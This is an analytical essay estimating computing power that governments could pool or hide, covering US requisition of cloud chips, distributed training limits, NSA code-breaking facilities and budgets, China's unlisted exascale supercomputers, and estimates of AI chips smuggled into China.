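The US government could in principle obtain far more computing power than any single company owns. Epoch AI estimates that the five US hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025. If four-fifths of those chips were running, the government could have obtained at most about 11 million H100e from these companies. But some of the chips are abroad, and the government would probably want to keep cloud services running for banks and hospitals. Even half of the running chips would give it more than three times the computing power OpenAI was using. China's ceiling was about 1 million H100e, plus smuggled chips and uncounted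 gaming cards. The Chinese state would find it harder to seize machines that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

There is no well-known case of a government switching a fleet of this size to one task, so the times below are judgements. Operators could probably stop other customers' work within hours and copy the new program and its data to each site within days. A job made of many independent parts could then start quickly on Nvidia chips. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips need different software, so adapting the program for them could take weeks or months. Preparing to train one model across several companies' sites would probably take months, and longer if the sites needed new network connections.

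The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium is a precedent for pooling computing power voluntarily. *COVID-19 Diagnostics, Tools, and Prevention* lists US national laboratories, NASA, IBM, Google Cloud, AWS and universities among its members. The consortium had 36 active projects at the time, so members could divide the machines among the projects without combining them all for a single calculation.

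### What separated machines can do together

Scattered machines can search for a cipher key about as fast as the same machines in one building, because each can test its own share of the keys. Training a large model is harder to divide, since the machines normally have to combine their results after every step. The delay this causes depends on the connection:

time per exchange = size of update ÷ speed of connection.

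For a model with 405 billion parameters, an update with two bytes per parameter is 810 gigabytes. Sending it would take about half a second at the B300's NVLink speed of 1.8 terabytes per second, 65 seconds over a 100-gigabit link between data centres, and almost four days over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second.

Developers can reduce the delay by letting each site train for many steps before exchanging results. If the chips wait during each exchange,

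share of time spent computing = training time between exchanges ÷ (training time between exchanges + time per exchange).

Suppose each step takes 10 seconds. With an exchange after every step, chips on the 100-gigabit link would spend 13% of their time computing. Exchanging after every 500 steps would raise this to 99%, but chips on the home connection would still spend only 1.5% of their time computing. Long gaps between exchanges also let the copies of the model drift apart, which can make training less effective.

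In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, a method for training one model on separate groups of machines that communicate infrequently. In tests with eight groups, it performed as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The company reported that the chips spent 83–96% of their time computing. Training on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of what GPT-3 needed, so the result is only weak evidence about much larger runs.

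Some parts of AI development are easier to spread across locations. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect released in 2025, contributors' machines generated practice answers, which a central cluster used to update the model. Large companies also have much faster links between their sites than volunteers do. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, so the capacity of one site isn't a safe upper bound on the computing power a hyperscaler can use in a training run.

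Memory also limits consumer hardware. Just storing the 810 gigabytes of parameters would take 34 RTX 4090s, and training needs several times as much memory. The cards would have to exchange data constantly over slow connections, which would leave much of their computing power idle.

Large jobs are also interrupted often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 H100s, or about one every three hours. If 16,000 volunteers each switched off their computer once a day, there would be an interruption about every five seconds. Folding@home can tolerate this because losing one machine affects only the simulation that machine was running. *FusionAI* proposes keeping some machines as backups, which improves reliability but leaves fewer machines for the main calculation.

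An estimate of pooled computing power needs a separate total for each kind of job. A company with 100,000 H100s at one site and a million gaming cards elsewhere would have about 430,000 H100e in total. It might use most of that to run many small AI models, but 100,000 would be a better estimate of what it could use to train one very large model.

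## Secret government computers: how far above the public record could they be?

Intelligence agencies hide their computing power as well as they can. Outsiders disagree about how much is hidden, and some think the agencies have machines far beyond anything published. In 2012, the journalist James Bamford quoted anonymous former officials who said that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had achieved a "computing breakthrough" against common forms of encryption (Freedom to Tinker, *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?*). The NSA has more money for code-breaking than any university, and good reasons to conceal what it buys.

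Others argue that an agency can hide what a machine does much more easily than how big it is. A secret machine still needs chips from a factory, electricity from a grid and money from a legislature, and outsiders can set an upper limit on each of these.

### An insider's claim from the 1990s

Around 1995, an official in the NSA's Office of Cryptanalytic Processing wrote in the agency's internal journal that the NSA had built the "largest single-site, single-mission supercomputer complex in the world". The agency released the article, *NSA and the Supercomputer Industry*, in 2012 with some passages blacked out.

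The official was in a good position to know, but even if the claim is true, a weapons laboratory with several missions, or an organisation with machines at several sites, could have had more computing power in total. The official gave no speed for the complex and no comparison with the next largest, so the claim is not enough to estimate how far ahead the NSA was.

Much of the article is better evidence for limits on the NSA's computing power. The NSA depended on one company, Cray Research, for its most demanding general-purpose work, because no other supplier sold machines that were as fast and as well balanced. It had also put almost $3 billion of development effort into software for Cray's machines. Cray's revenue was about $950 million a year, so the NSA could not have spent more than that with the company annually. Its spending must have been well below that, since the official warned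 that the NSA alone could not keep Cray healthy and urged other parts of the government to buy from it too. An agency with a secret supply of faster general-purpose machines would have had little reason to worry about Cray's survival.

The official also mentioned "special-purpose devices" for code-breaking, which the NSA developed with help from the same suppliers. We can't use Cray's revenue to put an upper limit on how powerful these devices were at code-breaking.

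### WindsorGreen

In December 2016, a security researcher came across hundreds of pages about WindsorGreen, an unannounced code-breaking computer, on an unprotected server at New York University. The university, IBM and the US Defense Department had worked on the computer together. The Intercept reported in 2017 that the papers dated from 2005 to 2012 and that the computer would not have been ready before 2014.

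WindsorGreen used a single-purpose chip (an ASIC), as EFF's DES cracker did. IBM expected this chip to be at least twice as fast as the one in an earlier machine, WindsorBlue, with half the area and, if possible, half the power. Meeting those targets would give at least four times the speed per watt and per unit of area.

Ordinary progress in chip manufacturing could explain this large improvement. The smallest features of the new chip were 32 nanometres across instead of 90, so about (90 ÷ 32)² ≈ 8 times as many transistors could fit in the same area. Intel was already selling chips with 22-nanometre features in 2012, so the secret in WindsorGreen was probably its design rather than its manufacturing process.

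Andrew Huang, a hardware researcher who reviewed the papers for The Intercept, thought that WindsorGreen would easily beat every machine on the TOP500 at code-breaking. He judged it "many orders of magnitude" ahead of the fastest code-breaking machines he had known of, although he had only looked quickly at its power and performance figures. His comparison applies only to code-breaking, because such a machine would perform very badly at other work.

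The papers are good evidence that the US government secretly had code-breaking hardware built. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, considered buying the earlier machine, WindsorBlue, and Norway's intelligence service reportedly bought a system based on it. But none of this shows how many WindsorGreen machines the government ordered, or whether IBM ever finished one. Even the NSA's role is an inference from the machine's purpose and from documents about its predecessors. An estimator can use WindsorGreen to judge what kinds of chip to allow for, but not to quantify the NSA's computing power.

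### The computing centre at Fort Meade

Construction budgets are much better evidence of size. In its *Fiscal Year (FY) 2012 Budget Estimates* (2011), the Department of Defense asked Congress to authorise a High Performance Computing Center for the NSA at Fort Meade, Maryland, with "60 MW of technical load", meaning 60 megawatts of IT power. The project would cost $895.6 million, made up of $860.6 million over three years and $35 million for planning and design.

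That money was meant to pay for a building rather than a supercomputer. The largest item was $225 million for electrical equipment, and the next was $118 million for mechanical systems. The department listed another $112 million, to come from other budgets, for furniture, equipment, and IT and security fittings.

Other reports give different costs for the same project. AFCEA's *Fort Meade to Build New High-performance Computing Center* puts the design and construction contract at $564.7 million, while AIwire's *NSA Uses Wastewater To Cool Massive Datacenter* (2014) gives about $815 million for two phases. The power figure is more consistent. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *High Performance Computing Center (HPCC), Fort Meade, MD* (2011), a notice to possible contractors, also specifies 60 megawatts, but it describes the same plan, so it isn't independent confirmation.

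The Corps also wanted a new substation rated at 150 megavolt-amperes, which could deliver at most 150 megawatts. If cooling and other building loads added 20% to the IT power, the substation could support up to 125 megawatts of IT power. Part of its capacity was probably a reserve, because the Corps wanted to maintain equipment without shutting the centre down. A best estimate of the site's IT power should therefore use 60 megawatts, and a strict upper bound should use 125.

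Floor space limits the centre much less than electricity does. AIwire estimates that its 70,000 square feet of computer space could hold about 7,000 racks, at ten square feet each. Sixty megawatts would provide only 8.6 kilowatts per rack, whereas a cabinet of 72 Nvidia GB200s needs about 150 kilowatts. The centre could power only about 400 of those cabinets, which would leave most of the floor empty.

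None of these documents shows what the NSA put in the building. According to the NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for Computing Center* (2013), the centre would open in 2016 to protect national security networks and warn of cyber threats. Much of that work needs storage and ordinary servers. DENIX's *S IT East Campus Reclaimed Water Team Nomination* (2019) lists a high performance computing centre among the buildings in the NSA's Fort Meade expansion. This is some evidence that the project went ahead, but not that the agency filled the centre with supercomputers.

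The NSA has other sites, so a limit for Fort Meade does not apply to the whole agency. *NSA Military Construction, Utah Datacenter FY 2010 Budget Estimates*, a budget text that a user copied to an internet forum, describes a data centre in Utah with 30 megawatts of technical load and enough supporting infrastructure to expand to 65. If that copy is accurate, Fort Meade and Utah together could have had 125 megawatts within their planned capacity.

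### What one code-breaking job would cost

An estimator can also start from a job the NSA would want to do, rather than from a building, and ask whether the agency could afford the computing. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues did this in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) for Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can tap. The study is often called Logjam, after an attack it introduced.

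The two computers first agree on a large prime number p and a smaller number g. Each picks a secret number, raises g to that power, and sends the other only the remainder after division by p. An eavesdropper who wants the key has to work backwards from a remainder to the secret number, a problem called a discrete logarithm. The fastest publicly known method is the number field sieve, and the work it requires grows roughly as

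work ∝ exp(1.923 × (ln p)^(1/3) × (ln ln p)^(2/3)).

Nearly all of that work depends only on the prime p, so an attacker who has done it once can break any connection that uses the same prime with about 30 more core-days of computing (a core-day is one processor core running for a day). Many internet services use the same few primes. Adrian and colleagues estimated that doing the work for a single 1024-bit prime would let an eavesdropper decrypt connections to 66% of VPN servers, which carry private traffic across the internet, and 26% of SSH servers, which allow remote login.

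The 2015 paper "Imperfect Forward Secrecy" estimated that the precomputation needed to attack one 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman prime would take about 45 million core-years. Sieving, which searches for useful relations between numbers, would take 10 million, and linear algebra, which combines the relations by solving an enormous set of equations, would take 35 million. The paper assumed that special-purpose hardware would be about 80 times more efficient, and concluded that a machine costing hundreds of millions of dollars could process one prime a year.

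The project is affordable only with the assumed 80-fold gain from special-purpose hardware. The 2012 budget for the US Consolidated Cryptologic Program, which includes the NSA, was $10.5 billion. Titan, a US supercomputer that Adrian and colleagues use for comparison, had 300,000 processor cores and cost $94 million, or about $313 per core. At that price, 45 million general-purpose cores would cost $14 billion, more than the program's entire budget for the year. Dividing by 80 gives about $176 million, which fits the study's estimate and is about 2% of that budget.

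In an updated version of the study, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) reduced the cost dramatically:

| For one 1024-bit prime | 2015 estimate | 2019 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sieving | 10 million core-years | 5 million core-years |
| Linear algebra | 35 million core-years | 1.1 million core-years |
| Total | 45 million core-years | About 6 million core-years |
| General-purpose machine to finish in a year, at Titan's price per core | $14 billion | $1.9 billion |
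| Special-purpose machine to finish in a year | Hundreds of millions of dollars | $13 million |

The main reason was that in 2016 another team actually solved the problem for a 768-bit prime, in about 4,900 core-years. Adrian and colleagues had expected it to take around 37,000. The formula above gives a 1,220-fold increase from 768 to 1024 bits, so a 1024-bit prime would take about 6 million core-years (4,900 × 1,220). Extrapolating this way can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, as Adrian and colleagues warn.

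The $13 million consists of $8 million for three million sieving chips and $5 million for linear algebra. It is probably too low for a finished machine, because the sieving estimate includes only $2 million for design and $2 per chip for manufacturing. EFF's DES cracker cost about seven times as much per chip as an earlier paper estimate implied, and a similar overrun here would raise the total to about $90 million. That is still less than 1% of the cryptologic budget.

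The study therefore makes a strong case that the NSA could afford to break a 1024-bit prime. Leaked NSA documents are consistent with it having done so, but don't prove it. They describe a system that sends the opening messages of a VPN connection to high-performance computers, which return the key. The system needs both sides of those messages and any password the two ends already share, as would an attack using discrete logarithms. The NSA also used malicious software in routers to read VPN traffic, but that method didn't need the opening messages, so it seems to have been separate.

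Adrian and colleagues find this evidence persuasive but "not dispositive", and two of them, J. Alex Halderman and Nadia Heninger, wrote in Freedom to Tinker that they could not prove the NSA was using the attack. In *NSA in P/poly*, Aaronson reports Halderman's argument that the attack was such good value that he would like to know why if the NSA wasn't using it. That is a fair argument about motive, but agencies sometimes miss opportunities, and the NSA may have had an easier way to get access.

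Even proof that the NSA had broken a prime would reveal little about its total computing power. By the 2019 estimate, breaking one takes either a modest special-purpose machine or about 6 million ordinary cores running for a year. If each core and its share of the server drew 10 watts, 6 million would need 60 megawatts, the planned capacity at Fort Meade. The 45 million cores in the original estimate would have needed 450 megawatts. If the original estimate is right, a break could have required special chips, but if the 2019 estimate is right, a year on ordinary ones could have been enough.

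### A power bound on a secret site

The Fort Meade plan makes it possible to bound what a large secret site could do at ordinary scientific computing:

computing power ≤ IT power × best known efficiency.

The Green500, a companion to the TOP500 list, ranks machines by their HPL score per watt. The leader in 2015 was Shoubu, a small Japanese machine that performed 7.03 billion operations per second per watt. According to TOP500, the leader in June 2026 was KAIROS in Toulouse, with 73.28 billion. The next table shows the speed a 60-megawatt machine would reach at each of these efficiencies, compared with the fastest public machine at the time, China's Tianhe-2 in 2015 and LineShine in June 2026.

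| | 2015 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best efficiency (billion operations per second per watt) | 7.03 | 73.28 |
| 60 megawatts at that efficiency | 0.42 exaFLOP/s | 4.4 exaFLOP/s |
| HPL score of the fastest public machine | 0.034 exaFLOP/s | 2.198 exaFLOP/s |
| Secret site ÷ public machine | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| The same ratio at the public machine's own efficiency | 3.4 | 1.4 |

The last row is more realistic because very small machines tend to lead the Green500, and TOP500 notes that efficiency tends to fall slightly as systems grow. KAIROS scored only 3.046 petaFLOP/s and drew about 42 kilowatts, so a 60-megawatt site would need more than 1,400 copies of it. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) lists LineShine's efficiency as about 52 billion operations per second per watt. With 60 megawatts, that efficiency would provide 3.1 exaFLOP/s, and El Capitan's efficiency of about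 61 billion would provide 3.7 exaFLOP/s.

The 2015 figures overstate how far the large public machines lagged in efficiency. By June 2016, around when the centre was due to open, China's Sunway TaihuLight had reached 93 petaFLOP/s and performed about 6 billion operations per second per watt. A 60-megawatt machine as efficient as TaihuLight would have been about 3.9 times as fast. Since TaihuLight was nearly as efficient as Shoubu, scale alone would account for the secret site's advantage.

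The advantage has shrunk because public machines now use much more electricity. Tianhe-2 drew 17.8 megawatts, less than a third of the planned capacity at Fort Meade, while LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts. If the site used the full 125 megawatts that the substation might support, every figure for it would roughly double, and the 2026 bound would be 9.2 exaFLOP/s, about four times LineShine's score.

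A best estimate should be lower than any of these bounds, because a site needs spare power for peaks. Pilz and colleagues use a ratio of peak to average power of 1.5, at which 60 megawatts would support an average of 40 megawatts. At LineShine's efficiency, that would give 2.1 exaFLOP/s, almost the same as LineShine's own performance.

Money may also have been a tighter limit than electricity. Titan drew about 8.2 megawatts, so filling 60 megawatts with machines like it would have cost nearly $700 million, and the NSA would have had to replace them every few years. Two code-breaking programmes that Adrian and colleagues identify in the leaked 2013 budget request, "Cryptanalytic IT Systems" and "PEO Program C", totalled $607 million, and the second may not have been for computers. The NSA could have spread the cost over several years, but it would still have been a major commitment.

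### Has the state lost its lead?

The government almost certainly no longer owns the most powerful computers for AI. The presumption that it did made sense when the NSA and the weapons laboratories were among the most important customers for the fastest machines. A 60-megawatt site filled with GB200s would hold about 73,000 H100e. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could use about 1.74 million H100e, about 24 times as much as such a site would hold. The 125 megawatts planned for Fort Meade and Utah would support about 150,000 H100e, half as many as Colossus 1 holds.

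An estimate based on the cryptologic budget is similar. If the programme had spent its entire $10.5 billion on chips at $25,000 per H100e, it could have bought 420,000 a year, or 1.26 million in three years. That would have left nothing for buildings, electricity or the people who intercept messages. The budget has probably grown since 2012. If it were now 50% larger, spending all of it on chips for three years would buy about 1.9 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI was using. With the $607 million for the two code-breaking programmes, the NSA could have bought at most 24,000 a year.

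Recent construction requests are consistent with this, although they are weaker evidence. In *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025), the NSA asked for $981.6 million for three projects, none with a title that suggests a computing centre. Nearly all the money was for a cryptologic centre in Texas and a building at Fort Meade. Either could include computer rooms, but the whole request was about a seventh of what the hardware in xAI's Colossus had cost by March 2025.

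The best objection is that an agency could rent computers from a cloud company under a classified contract instead of building its own, so the cost would not appear in a construction budget. This could hide a good deal of computing from the public, but the chips would still be part of the supplier's fleet and the world total. The agency would also have to outbid commercial customers or requisition the machines.

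The case is less clear for 64-bit simulation. Some commercial clusters of H100s could probably beat the government's El Capitan on the HPL benchmark, but fleets of newer AI chips might not. A secret government machine a few times faster than El Capitan is possible. One a hundred times faster would need roughly 3 gigawatts at El Capitan's efficiency, more than three times the capacity of the largest known AI data centre, and would be very hard to hide.

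### What special-purpose chips could still hide

The power bound of 4.4 exaFLOP/s does not apply to chips like WindsorGreen's, which may not perform floating-point operations at all. A bound for code-breaking has to use the energy needed to test one key:

keys per second ≤ IT power ÷ energy per key.

Bitcoin mining chips give a rough idea of what is possible. At 20 joules per trillion hashes, 60 megawatts would allow 3 × 10^18 hashes a second. If testing a key took the same energy, the site could try every possible key in the following times:

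| Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 56 bits | 0.02 seconds |
| 80 bits | 4.7 days |
| 90 bits | 13 years |
| 128 bits | 3.6 trillion years |

Secrecy could conceal the largest advantage over public machines in specialized code-breaking hardware. Huang guessed that WindsorGreen might have made some types of encryption about 100 times easier to break by brute force. An outsider who knew a site's electricity supply but assumed it used ordinary processors could therefore underestimate its code-breaking speed by a factor of 100 or more. But a hundredfold gain offsets only 6.6 bits of key length, so it wouldn't make it feasible to break a 128-bit key by brute force.

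Chip factory capacity would hardly limit a project like this. If 500 of the sieving chips in the Logjam study fitted on each silicon wafer, three million would need 6,000 wafers, and a large factory can process several times that number in a month. The manufacturer would know about the order, but analysts who follow the industry's total output probably wouldn't notice it. They would be much more likely to notice a secret fleet of a million AI chips, which would use large amounts of scarce memory and packaging.

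An agency might also know better methods than the public. Between 2015 and 2019, the public estimate of the computation needed for a 1024-bit prime fell more than sevenfold, thanks to better software and mathematics and a real 768-bit calculation to extrapolate from. If the NSA had found such improvements earlier, outsiders who saw only the results could have mistaken them for seven times as much hardware. An agency's construction budget and electricity supply don't limit this kind of advantage.

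Cipher designers can deal with both possibilities by using longer keys. Adrian and colleagues recommend primes of at least 2048 bits for Diffie–Hellman. Doubling the length from 1024 bits multiplies the work of an attack by about a billion, according to the formula for the number field sieve. An agency with chips 100 times better than expected, ten times as many of them, and a method needing a tenth of the work would gain a factor of 10,000. A 2048-bit prime would still take it about 100,000 times as long as a 1024-bit prime takes an attacker without those advantages.

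## Unreported computing in China

Outsiders can partly check their estimates of China's computing power, which they can't do for the NSA because it does not publish the speed of its machines. China's supercomputing centres kept at least two of the world's fastest machines off the TOP500, but scientists published work they had done on those machines, and in 2026 another Chinese machine entered the list in first place. Part of China's stock of AI chips is also hidden, and analysts have tried to measure it from sales records, customs data and criminal cases.

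### OceanLight and Tianhe-3

Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer in Wuxi, scored 93 petaFLOP/s on HPL in June 2016, nearly three times the score of Tianhe-2, the Chinese machine that led the TOP500 before it. TaihuLight was still first in 2017. The next Chinese machine to lead the list was LineShine, in June 2026.

China had much faster machines well before then. The Next Platform, a publication about supercomputing, reported in late 2021 that two Chinese systems had passed 1 exaFLOP/s on HPL that March. They were OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight, and Tianhe-3, built by the National University of Defense Technology. Japan's Fugaku led the TOP500 at the time with 0.442 exaFLOP/s, so each Chinese machine was more than twice as fast.

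The year China stopped submitting its best machines depends on what one counts. A Chinese machine last led the Top500 list in 2017, but the first reported case of an owner withholding a machine that would have led was in 2021. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* also puts the change at around 2021. Smaller machines stayed on the list for longer. After the US machine Frontier took first place, China still had more systems than any other country, according to Chik's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*. By November 2026 it had only 18.

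Outsiders learned about the two hidden machines partly from papers that the machines' users submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific work on supercomputers. Such a paper shows that a machine exists and how fast one program ran on it. That speed is a lower bound on the machine's theoretical peak at the same precision, but the peak can be much higher. The brain simulation on LineShine, for example, reached 1.1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used.

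A paper is more useful if it describes the processors, because an outsider can then estimate the HPL score:

HPL score ≈ number of processors × theoretical peak per processor × HPL utilisation.

Utilisation on HPL ranges from 51% for Aurora to 82% for Fugaku. A machine with a theoretical peak of 1.5 exaFLOP/s could therefore score between about 0.8 and 1.2 exaFLOP/s, so this calculation alone might not show whether it had passed 1 exaFLOP/s.

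For OceanLight and Tianhe-3, The Next Platform relied on people close to the benchmark runs. It gave no exact scores but expected Frontier to rank well above both. Frontier now scores 1.353 exaFLOP/s, which suggests roughly 1.0 to 1.35 exaFLOP/s for each. The top of that range is uncertain because Frontier was not yet on the list when The Next Platform made the comparison.

Jack Dongarra, one of the TOP500's organisers, told Chik that the machines were real ("We know they exist") but that nobody had officially submitted results for them. One reader who commented on The Next Platform's report suspected that China had not achieved what it claimed, and another asked whether "exascale" meant a theoretical peak or a measured speed, and on which benchmark.

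It is fair to question the measurements. The Next Platform specified HPL as the benchmark, but without a submission outsiders could not check the size of the problem or the time it took. It also said that the applications in the prize papers were "cherry-picked", and that China had earlier built a system merely to do well on the TOP500. The papers are good evidence that the machines existed and did serious work, but the evidence for their exact speed is much weaker.

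### Reasons for the silence

Chinese researchers told Dongarra that they weren't allowed to submit results, according to Tom's Hardware. He took this as an attempt to avoid US attention rather than a sign that the machines were slow. The US government had put the Wuxi centre and Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell them. A Chinese scientist involved in the project told Chik that "trade frictions" had made China more reluctant to share information.

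The timing suggests that the owners feared future sanctions and weren't just reacting to new ones. The United States restricted dealings with the organisations behind both exascale machines in April 2021, a month after the benchmark runs. But that same month, a contact at a Chinese centre told The Next Platform that the results would be kept quiet, and the publication concluded that the decision came early, perhaps before the tests.

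Other people told The Next Platform they thought China didn't want to take first place only to lose it to Frontier a few months later. One suggested that China hoped to make the TOP500 less important by leaving it. These explanations are less convincing. Frontier was late, and even a short time in first place would have made China the first country with an exascale machine on the list.

If fear of sanctions was the main reason for the omissions, record-breaking machines are more likely to be missing from the TOP500 than ordinary ones, because their owners have more to lose by revealing them. The list would then be least reliable for the machines that matter most in estimating an actor's maximum computing power.

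### LineShine as a test

Outsiders knew before June 2026 that China could build exascale machines, but LineShine had not been listed, according to TOP500. Even after its debut, its owners did not say which company designed its processors or which factory made them. Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, has attributed the design to Huawei, and the project's pilot phase reportedly used Huawei servers.

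LineShine's 2.198 exaFLOP/s is about 24 times the score of TaihuLight, the last Chinese machine to lead the list, so an estimate of China's best machine based on TaihuLight would have been far too low. An estimate based on the reports about OceanLight and Tianhe-3 would have been too low by a factor of about two. That is a modest error for five-year-old evidence, equivalent to growth of only about 16% a year. Addison Snell, who heads the supercomputing research firm Intersect360 Research, said he was surprised that China had submitted the machine, but not by its speed.

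LineShine's owners may have had less to fear from publicity. Tom's Hardware notes that the machine's main parts are all Chinese, which leaves the United States few supplies to cut off, and that the project reportedly received no public funding. Other owners may have more to fear, so LineShine's debut doesn't show that China has gone back to submitting its best machines.

In November 2026, TOP500 said that no other big system from China had been reported. This is only weak evidence that no other exists. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 would both have ranked in the top six if they were still running at 1 exaFLOP/s or more, but neither appeared on the list. They may have been shut down by then, since The Next Platform puts the average life of such a machine at five years, but they were also missing from the list when they were new.

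How much the silence should change an analyst's opinion depends on how likely an owner is to stay silent:

new odds that a machine exists = old odds × chance of silence if it exists ÷ chance of silence if it doesn't.

Suppose an analyst thought there was a 50% chance of a second Chinese machine as fast as LineShine, and a 90% chance that its owner would not submit it if it existed. If there is no such machine, there will certainly be no submission. Seeing no submission therefore lowers the odds that the machine exists from 1 to 0.9, and the probability from 50% to 47%. If the analyst instead thought that LineShine's debut had made owners much more open, and that half would now submit, the probability would drop to 33%.

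Electricity gives a better limit. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the larger known Chinese AI sites, has about 170 megawatts of IT power. With that supply and LineShine's efficiency of 52 billion operations per second per watt, a supercomputer would score about 8.9 exaFLOP/s, four times LineShine's score. A hidden Chinese machine would need a larger power supply or more efficient processors to exceed this.

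### Legal imports and Chinese-made chips

Even several hidden supercomputers would make little difference to China's computing power for AI. LineShine amounts to about 22,000 H100e, or 2% of the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Ten more machines like it would add 22%. Most of the uncertainty about China's total comes from AI chips.

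The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later, and restricted the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and then the H20 to comply with the rules at the time, so Epoch AI can count most legal sales by assigning these models to China. It infers A800 and H800 sales from China's 19% share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in that period. Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, and Epoch AI assumes that Chinese customers bought 10–20% of those sold before the 2022 restrictions.

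The H20 is the easiest chip to check. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which at $12,000 each is about 1.5 million chips. At 0.15 H100e per chip, they amount to about 225,000 H100e.

Huawei doesn't publish how many AI chips it makes, so Epoch AI combines estimates from other analysts. It assumes that Huawei sold everything it produced, and that all the buyers were Chinese. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article on a newsletter about China and technology, uses Epoch AI's data for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and adds nine smaller Chinese designers:

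| Chips | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | 238,000 | 155,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.50 million | 224,000 |
| AMD | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Nine other Chinese designers | 1.20 million | 204,000 |
| Total | 4.4 million | 1.37 million |

This total is higher than Epoch AI's 1 million partly because Epoch AI includes only one of the nine smaller designers, Cambricon. The other eight account for about 160,000 H100e. The rest of the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate for Chinese-made chips, for which ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e.

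*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China had 788 exaFLOP/s of 16-bit AI computing power in June 2025, according to official statistics, and that the research firm IDC expected 1,037 by December. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit peak gives the equivalent of about 800,000 H100s in June and 1.05 million in December. The December figure is close to Epoch AI's total, but it isn't clear whether the official count includes smuggled chips.

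### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's ownership data originally left out smuggled chips, because chip companies' revenue doesn't show where a chip ends up. On 30 April 2026 Epoch AI added an estimate of smuggled chips, which it keeps separate from its figures for official Chinese customers because it doesn't know how much the two groups of buyers overlap.

One method behind the estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists believe went missing or were sent to China instead of their stated destination. These allegations cover about 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up almost 90% of that.

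The larger case involves about 141,000 H100e. US prosecutors allege a scheme to send China $2.5 billion of servers made by the US company Supermicro. A Supermicro co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026), and the case does not name the company itself. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 chips would amount to about 111,000 H100e, but the gap doesn't prove that they went to China.

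To get from allegations to a total, the estimator has to allow for both false reports and undetected smuggling:

smuggled chips = alleged chips that reached China × share of allegations that are accurate ÷ share of smuggling detected.

Suppose three-quarters of the chips in the Supermicro case and half of those in the Megaspeed case reached China. Adding the smaller cases gives about 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of reporting is accurate and that outsiders have detected about 25% of smuggling, so the total would be 191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or about 610,000 H100e. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

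The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where it puts detection at 25% and 33%. Its range for chip smuggling is 10% to 80%, although a note in the same report gives the upper limit as 60%. In the example above, a rate of 80% would lower the total to about 190,000 H100e, and a rate of 10% would raise it to 1.5 million.

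Epoch AI's other method starts from the market for restricted chips inside China:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that go through sellers.

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, most of them handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Seventy-five sellers with 1,600 chips each, near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, would handle 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers, so the total would be about 146,000. The true figure could easily be higher, because a few very large sellers can handle more chips than all the others combined.

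Over 2024 and 2025, this second method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods by averaging random draws from each and obtained 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined range is narrower than either method's own range, which is hard to justify because both methods draw on some of the same press reports and cases. A cautious analyst could instead use a range of about 200,000 to 2.3 million.

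Two earlier estimates used similar simulations. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated smuggling in 2024 by extrapolating from known cases. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and made its own estimate for 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
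| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because the two assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which count for about 2.5 H100e each, while ChinaTalk assumed a larger share of H100s. Their estimates of the number of chips differ by less than a quarter.

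ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case. Such a large change from one case suggests that analysts still know about too few cases to give a firm number.

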